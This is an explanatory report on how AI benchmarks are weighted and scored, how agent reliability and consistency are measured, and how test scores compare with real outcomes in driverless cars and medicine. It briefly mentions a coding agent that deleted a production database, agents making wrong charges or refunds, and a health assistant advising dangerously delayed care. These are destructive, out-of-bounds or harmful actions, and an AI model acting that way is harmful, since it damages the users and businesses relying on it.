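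They also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The changes in weight were large, with the heaviest benchmark in each draw getting about 41% of the weight on average. The top model changed in 12% of draws when the random weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they were concentrated on a few benchmarks. Dropping MMLU-Pro, the most redundant of the six, moved the leader to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

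Only 23 of 4,576 models ever came first, so a buyer can use this leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, but not to pick a winner from that shortlist. The winner also isn't necessarily good at any particular job. For example, the leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

Other benchmarks overlap too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, as of May 2026. Two underlying factors explained over 90% of the differences between models on the benchmarks they shared. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That is accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands, but leading models often differ by less. The scores also come from developers and outside testers who used different settings. In an argument for deploying a model, twenty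 good scores may provide little more evidence than five.

Some researchers try to correct the weights for overlap. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) derives weights from descriptions of the benchmarks and discusses "clone-robust" schemes, which are meant to keep near-copies of a test from gaining extra influence. Removing this double counting doesn't bring the weights closer to the mix of tasks in deployment. If 80% of an assistant's work is the kind that both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard measure, counting it twice might improve the forecast.

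### Weights hidden in a scoring rule

A formula can give some tasks far more influence than others without mentioning weights at all. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared two benchmarks that ask AI agents to make existing software run faster. GSO has 102 tasks and counts a task as a success if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as an expert's solution. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and divides the agent's speedup on each by the expert's. It then combines these ratios *r* with a harmonic mean:

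score = number of tasks / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + …)

Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. An agent that matches the expert on every task scores 1. If it matches the expert on 497 tasks but its ratio on the last is 0.001 or lower, its score drops by two thirds, to 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. In the published results, the worst ten of the 498 tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of each agent's total weight.

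Eight agents appeared on both leaderboards, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.45. GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When the researchers re-scored the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's pass-or-fail rule, without changing the agents' code, the correlation rose to 0.76. With so few agents, that is a modest change. The number of pairs that the two leaderboards ordered differently fell from 9 to 6, out of 28.

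Scoring both benchmarks by the same rule doesn't guarantee that they agree. When the researchers applied the harmonic mean to GSO's results instead, the correlation dropped to 0.24. They also kept the harmonic mean on SWE-fficiency but raised the floor to 0.5, so that a failed task could count at most twice as much as one that matched the expert. This changed the ranks of six of the eight agents. The better rule depends on how a company will use the agent. A team that tests every change and discards the slow ones loses little from a single bad result, while a team that releases changes automatically might want a score that penalizes bad results heavily.

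Plain averages have hidden weights too. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, averages nine measures, six of which are marked by an LLM judge, so the judge's marks make up two thirds of the score. Giving those six measures the same total weight as the other three hardly changed the ranking. Components with equal weight can also differ in influence, as *What Comes Next?* (2026) points out for a benchmark of illustrated and narrated stories. If every system scores between 88% and 90% on one component and between 20% and 80% on another, the second largely determines the ranking. The paper tested 18 ways of combining the benchmark's seven components. Every resulting ranking had a correlation of at least 0.905 with the original, but the top system sometimes changed.

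### Gans's model of uneven reliability

Equal weights may also make systems look more reliable than users find them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a ten-metre bridge that has one span of two metres and one of eight, where longer spans are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the two spans gets five metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the journey on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox.

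In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The AI system knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The expected squared error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap, and over a gap of length *X* it averages *X*/6. A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight therefore reports the average gap length divided by 6. Users' tasks can fall anywhere on the line, so they land in long gaps more often. Their average error is larger by a factor of

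1 + CV²

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. With evenly spaced points, CV is 0 and the benchmark is right. With points scattered at random, CV is 1 and users experience twice the error that the benchmark reports. Adding more random points reduces both figures but leaves the ratio at two, so the benchmark score can keep improving without ever becoming a good guide to the level. A company that adopts the system as soon as its benchmark error looks tolerable may then have employees who would be better off without it.

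An unweighted average can also put two things in the wrong order. A bridge with spans of one, one and eight metres has a shorter average span than a bridge with two spans of five metres (3.3 metres against 5). But for a person crossing, each span counts in proportion to its length, and the first bridge then has the longer average (6.6 metres against 5).

The argument depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line, however much the system has learned about each part of it. In practice, the most common questions may also be the ones that appear most often in training data. Most of users' tasks would then fall in the short spans, and a benchmark that weighted every topic equally would understate how well the system works for them. Gans's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure which case is more common, so the factor of two isn't a suitable correction for a real score.

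Gans's practical proposal doesn't depend on that assumption. He recommends estimating each domain's share of use from logs and publishing a score weighted by those shares for each of a few typical settings, such as office work or coding. An evaluator without logs can report how much accuracy varies between domains, or the score that 10% of domains fall below. Tests of rare but serious failures should have a separate score so that the average doesn't hide their results.

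### The case for equal weights

Equal weights are easy to explain, and anyone can recompute the score. They also make it harder to choose weights that flatter a product. Assistant A beats assistant B whenever deliveries make up more than half of the mix, so A's vendor could honestly publish a weighted score in which A wins. Any system that leads in at least one group will come first if that group gets enough weight.

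Complicated methods may end up close to equal weights. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely capable models use them. It sets the weights automatically, based on how much each measure varies and how little it overlaps with the others, and the three weights came out at 33%, 36% and 32%.

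Equal weights also have a mathematical justification when a composite has two components. If two benchmarks are on a common scale and have a correlation of ρ, Sha and Zhao prove that no positive weights can give the composite a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both of them. Equal weights achieve this maximum. It is 0.87 at ρ = 0.5, which is roughly the correlation between MATH and the story-reasoning test MuSR across all the leaderboard's models. In a selection of 188 better-known models, the two benchmarks were negatively correlated (ρ = −0.64), and the maximum was 0.42. Equal weights are still the best compromise in that case, but a buyer who needs mathematics would do better to ignore the composite and look at MATH.

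Equal weights are not neutral, though. On AcuityBench, weighting every case equally makes emergencies half of the score because of the mix of cases in the available collections. The retailer can get most of the benefits of both approaches if it publishes the accuracy and number of cases for each group, so that readers can apply their own weights, and sets the weights for its own decision before it sees any scores.

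### When reweighting should improve a forecast

Reweighting improves the estimate of deployment accuracy only if accuracy differs between groups and the evaluator knows the deployment mix reasonably well. The estimated mix doesn't have to be exact. If the retailer believes that 70% of its questions concern refunds and the true figure is 60%, a tenth of the total weight is on the wrong group, and the score is off by a tenth of the accuracy gap between the two groups. That is 7.5 points for A and 2.5 for B.

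Reweighting also makes the score less precise, so it helps only when correcting the mix removes more error than the added noise introduces. With 180 delivery questions and 20 refund questions, matching the real mix moves 60% of the total weight from delivery to refunds. For an assistant that is right about 90% of the time, this reduces the expected squared error only if its accuracies on the two kinds of question differ by more than about seven points.

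Reweighting can change which of two systems ranks higher only if one system's lead varies between groups. If an assistant leads another by four points on both deliveries and refunds, reweighting may correct both overall scores but can't change which assistant is ahead. If the refund questions in the test are easier than the ones customers send, giving them more weight may move an assistant's score further from its accuracy in deployment.

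These are arguments about what should happen, and the studies of weighting described here don't test them, because they compare scores and rankings with one another and not with field outcomes. The studies show how sensitive a result is to the weights, but not which weights predict best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise treats the agreement between its own statistical rankings of AI agents and an existing leaderboard as a check on sensitivity, not a measure of accuracy. A direct test would fix the equal weights and the deployment weights in advance, score several systems with each set, and then check which scores came closer to the failure rates in use and which ranked the systems correctly. One deployed system would be enough for a first check of how close the scores come to the failure rate, but checking the ranking needs many more. A developer with access to real conversations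 can avoid choosing weights by replaying a random sample of them, because each kind of request then appears about as often as users send it.

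## Measuring reliability beyond average accuracy

Testing an AI system once on each of a random sample of real requests can give a good estimate of how often it succeeds, but not of whether it will succeed again on the same request. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a retailer's tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 80% and fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both would score about 80% on a test that runs each task once. If the retailer runs each task five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks and the erratic agent on about 33% (0.8⁵).

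A customer who asks once has an 80% chance of a good result from either agent. But staff can take over the requests that the steady agent always gets wrong. With the erratic agent, two customers with identical claims may get different decisions, and no kind of request is safe to leave to it. The erratic agent is better if the retailer can check each result and try again, because it succeeds at least once in five attempts on 99.97% of tasks. Retrying is less useful for refunds, because the retailer can't easily take back money it has already paid.

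### Two measures of consistency

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If *p*ₜ is the chance of success on task *t*, then

pass^k = average over tasks of *p*ₜᵏ

Since nobody knows *p*ₜ, an evaluator runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and works out what share of the possible sets of *k* runs contain only successes:

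C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for *k* = 2 is 60%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all eight attempts at a task only about 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have done so about 2% of the time. So GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Part of the variation came from the simulated customer, which could word the same request differently each time.

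Pass^k rises with accuracy as well as with consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tries to isolate consistency with a different formula:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

where *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The steady agent's outcome consistency is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0.36. With only five runs per task, however, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average, because small samples often look more one-sided than the true odds. An agent that never completes a task also gets a perfect 1 on it, and drops to 0 when it learns to complete the task half the time. A fall in consistency can therefore be a sign of progress.

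### How consistent current models are

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work released in September, ran each task eight times:

| Model | One run | All of 2 | All of 4 | All of 8 | At least 1 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 60% | 50% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 33% | 23% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 29% | 18% | 13% | 76% |
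| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 44% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same accuracy, but Sol is more consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 16 points lower than both on a single run, but over eight runs it matches Sol and scores higher than Astra.

Sol's advantage does not carry over to other work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 87% of the tasks at least once but only 22% every time. GPT-6 Astra passed 46.9% every time, the second-highest share, although it came fifth on accuracy, with 58.3%. A model that is consistent at one kind of work may be erratic at another, so a retailer has to measure consistency on its own tasks.

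A single-run ranking is still a reasonable first guess at the ranking over repeated runs. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tests agents on programming in a game engine, and its rankings by one run and by all five runs had a correlation of 0.90. The scores changed much more than the rankings. Claude Fable 5, which came first on accuracy, scored 65.5% on one run and 48.8% on all five.

A stable overall score across repeated runs of a benchmark is not evidence that a model performs consistently on individual tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark from November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least stable results of any model on individual tasks but the most stable overall score, because the changes cancelled out. Across 23,392 attempts, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. Results from short tasks will therefore overstate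 an agent's reliability on long ones.

### Twelve measures and what they found

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into four dimensions, including consistency, with twelve measures across them. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
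| | Kinds of action | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and computing vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
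| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where any occurred |

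An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. For example, if it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't help staff decide which answers to check.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent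 rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and newer models broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

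Rewording a request caused many models more trouble than a broken tool. Most scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to changes in the environment, while robustness to wording varied widely and improved only modestly in the latest models. But the fault test was mild. It triggered a fault on one tool call in five, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the test program retried the call up to three times with rising odds of success, so an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

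The paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover a small part of agents' work, that it used only one scaffold for each, and that its choice of measures is partly subjective. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

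The study also does not test whether the twelve measures predict field outcomes. The researchers look back at three public failures, including a case where a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, and conclude that their measures could have exposed each weakness before release. Nobody had taken those measurements beforehand, so the conclusion rests on hindsight. It is a reason to run the tests, but it provides no basis for converting a consistency score of 0.7 into an incident rate.

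### Whether enough accuracy would make this unnecessary

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability needs its own measures. Those measures might become redundant if models keep improving, because a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts this for a perfect system, but argues that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

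The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. An agent with average accuracy *a* must pass all five attempts on between *a*⁵ and *a* of the tasks. At 80% accuracy, that range is 33% to 80%. At 99%, it is only 95% to 99%, so measuring consistency separately adds little information.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) supports the objection more directly. It gave 19 models 467 tasks in which each call to a piece of software depends on earlier ones. The strongest models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when they had to succeed on all five runs instead of one, while the small gpt-5.4-mini lost 26.3 points. On these tasks, more capable models were also much more consistent. On *FinancialAuditBench*, however, even Claude Opus 5.5 lost 21 points over five runs. As models become more capable, they may become consistent on some tasks well before others, and a buyer can find out which by running the test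 several times.

The severity of failures matters even when accuracy is high. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time still fails 1,000 times in a million requests, and those failures could be spelling mistakes or deleted customer records.

### How bad the failures are

In the Princeton study, a language model rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The worst violation on a task determines that task's weight, and the safety score is

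1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight on those tasks)

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score 0.99 on safety, and averaging that with the other dimensions would hide the danger. The researchers recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

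But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. On its scale, the worst harm is only four times as bad as a minor one, whereas the retailer's rare $1,009 failure cost 112 times as much as an ordinary $9 one. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which could be a few dollars or several thousand.

Two proposals are meant to keep severe failures visible. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton researchers ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts their measures but doesn't combine them into one score. It proposes setting a minimum acceptable result for each measure before testing starts, so that a good result on one can't make up for a dangerous result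 on another.

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) show that a pass-or-fail mark can hide how large an error is. They asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2, since overtaken by newer models, to write 20 scripts for the same task, a 2016 competition in which statisticians had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. Three scripts did not run, and eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human entries. Two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, whereas statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

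The average error of these scripts would be meaningless, because the two worst would determine it. Larger errors also aren't always more harmful. A user sees at once that a script has crashed and would probably not believe an effect of 100 billion standard deviations. Another script's error of about 3 is also very large but might be easier to miss. The study covers one model and one task, so it shows how widely errors can vary, but not how often errors of this size occur elsewhere.

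### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose an agent fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 200 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n* for *n* trials, and the retailer needs about 4,700 trials in total. Even an agent that fails only once in 10,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials and missing the target by bad luck.

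The trials also have to come from the right population. Running τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks 116 times each would produce 3,016 trials, but they would reveal little about a 27th kind of request. The grader also has to detect failures. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures show only that the true failure rate is below 1 in 500. The same calculation applies to studies of rare harms in medicine.

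Testing alone is an impractical way to show that the rarest failures are rare enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight with one aircraft. Aviation standards therefore also require evidence about how engineers designed and checked a system.

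### Evidence from exposure

Some systems build up enough use for their safety record to become evidence in its own right. The driverless taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
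|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Serious injury or death, all areas | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Evidence of this kind avoids several weaknesses of a benchmark. The cases come from real driving, so nobody has to write them or guess their proportions, and the outcome measured is injury rather than a grader's mark. But this evidence can be collected only after the system is on the road, where its failures can hurt people.

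The comparison also depends on choices that Waymo made. Its figures for human drivers exclude freeways and include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The reduction also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the human rate is much higher in San Francisco, so a different mix of cities could change the overall percentage even if the cars drove exactly as before. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. It publishes its data, and federal rules require the crash reports.

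A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, is a partly independent check on Waymo's figures. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure, although about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty and so had no occupants who could be injured.

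The check is only partly independent because the mileage came from Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, so the team could not calculate a rate for Cruise, a rival with 41 comparable crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the rate for human drivers, but it was based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that the overall result may not apply to new cities or other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

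Even the 50 million miles in the IIHS study are too few to show whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The cars had none, but human drivers in the same places had only about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, there would have been a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in the study. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that the cars' rate was below the human one. It would take about 215 million miles with one fatal crash and about 285 million with two. Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

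Driving suits this kind of evidence unusually well. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. For a taxi, the failure is a crash, the period is a number of miles, and the conditions are surface streets in named cities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that none of these three terms is yet well defined for general AI agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, its users may ask for anything, and the software around it keeps changing.

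The retailer can define a similar rate for a narrow job, such as how many refunds the system wrongly promises per 1,000 conversations on its website. A false promise, unlike a crash, leaves no physical damage, so staff have to read a random sample of conversations to count them. The system also has to stay the same while they count. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions, which gives enough data to measure the service as a whole but does not establish that the newest version is as safe as earlier ones. Waymo assesses each release separately before launch. If the retailer's vendor replaces the model in June, 3,000 conversations from March with no false promises are evidence only about the old model.

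## Comparing scores with outcomes in medicine

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have compared language models' test scores with what happened when people used the models. The evidence comes from several countries and mostly concerns models that newer ones have since replaced. It includes results on exam questions, experiments with volunteers, and a randomized trial with thousands of patients.

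### What medical benchmarks report

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Twenty-one test knowledge, often with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fifteen imitate part of a clinician's work, and three do both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests, 45% to 69% on the practice tests and 40% to 50% on tests of safety. The paper concludes that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

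However, that gap is between two kinds of test, and a lower score on the harder kind does not show how patients would fare. An earlier review that Gong and colleagues cite found that only 5% of 761 evaluations used data from real patient care. The practice figures also use different units. The 60% for HealthBench is a share of the points in physicians' scoring criteria, while the 69.7% for MedAgentBench is a share of tasks completed.

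The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of test. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases that unfold in stages. Average accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Many questions have several right options, and under a stricter rule a model fails a question unless it picks all of them and no wrong ones. Under that rule, models often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. They did best on the final diagnosis, when all the findings were available. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the models might do better in normal use.

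### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how well people assessed medical scenarios when given language models to help. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each worked through up to two of ten invented scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three physicians had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

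The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of a little under half. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in at most 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

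The 94.9% figure is generous to the models because they received physician-drafted scenarios that included every relevant symptom. The scoring rule also favors long lists, since one relevant condition was enough, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Both points make the models' own score less impressive, but they don't affect the comparison between the models' users and the control group.

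### Where the information went missing

The transcripts show losses in both directions:

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one while talking with a participant | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

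Some information never reached the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the user added more later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

Participants were also hardly better than chance at telling the models' good suggestions from the bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then wrote down, 38.7% were relevant.

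A simple formula shows how these losses combine. Let *a* be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the person names one after the model has mentioned it, and *f*₀ the chance that the person names one when the model hasn't. The share of people who succeed is then

*a* *f*₁ + (1 − *a*) *f*₀

In the experiment, *a* averaged about 69%. The paper doesn't report *f*₁ and *f*₀, but if *f*₀ was 10%, then *f*₁ was at most about 46%. Improving the model enough to raise *a* by ten points would then improve people's results by less than four points.

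The two *f* values can also differ between models, which could change their ranking. Command R+ came last when tested alone and first at mentioning a relevant condition in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models in conversation are within the margin of error, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking can change.

Expert users lose information too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance were no better at reading chest X-rays than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Experts can also accept advice they should reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions without being told that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the model improved their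 overall accuracy but also led them to rely on false information.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores on exam questions could have predicted the participants' results, and found that the two were largely uncorrelated. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. This gave 30 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and scenario. The model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their success rate at choosing the level of care in 26. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

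The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in level. The tinnitus scenario had only six matching exam questions, and the scenario about bleeding around the brain had ten. A score of 80% on ten questions has a standard error of about 13 points, and noise of that size can hide a real relationship. The correlation also compares scenarios rather than models, so exam scores that don't predict whether people will do better with gallstones than with pneumonia might still rank models correctly.

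Simulated patients are meant to make testing more realistic. The team told a language model to play a patient with one of the scenarios, consult one of the three assistants and answer the same two questions. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. For naming conditions, the simulated result is closer to the human result than the 94.9% the models scored alone, but still far above it. For the level of care, the simulation predicted human results no better than testing the model alone.

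The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients did ten points better at choosing the level of care, people did only 2.0 to 3.3 points better, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two. Simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Benchmarks such as τ-bench, which use a language model as the customer, may have the same weakness, although booking a flight involves fewer unfamiliar terms than describing a symptom.

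### Have newer models closed the gap?

The Oxford experiment used models that were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models, so the 34.5% is not an estimate for current chatbots.

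The newer studies had no live users, but they tested skills that the Oxford participants needed the model to have. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations in which the patient reveals information gradually. At each turn, the model has to choose correctly among four actions, such as recommending care or asking for more information. GPT-5.5 sorted the models' replies into those four actions. With a short instruction about the task, the models scored between 47 and 63 out of 100. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so. If the model doesn't ask, people who leave out a symptom will often get advice based on incomplete information.

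*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most benchmarks skip this stage because they start with a finished case instead of testing whether a model can build one from a person's account. The paper also describes Ramaswamy and colleagues' evaluation of ChatGPT Health, in which the system advised people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that required an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). On AcuityBench, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 99% of emergencies. These results come from different systems and different cases, but a buyer who saw only one of them would think the question was more settled than it is.

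### From Kenyan vignettes to Kenyan clinics

Three studies from Kenya come closer to a full path from test score to patient outcome. They overlap in time, location and even some authors, but they did not test the same models:

| | Vignette benchmark | Quality study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | July–August 2025 | January–April 2025 | April–July 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
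| Who answered or decided | The model alone | A clinician, with or without the tool | A clinician, with or without the tool |
| What was measured | Ratings of written answers | Errors that physicians found in visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 short cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six family physicians rated answers from five models and from local doctors on a scale of 1 to 5, without being told who had written them. The models did better in nine of eleven categories. For following medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The widest gap was in leaving out critical information, where the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

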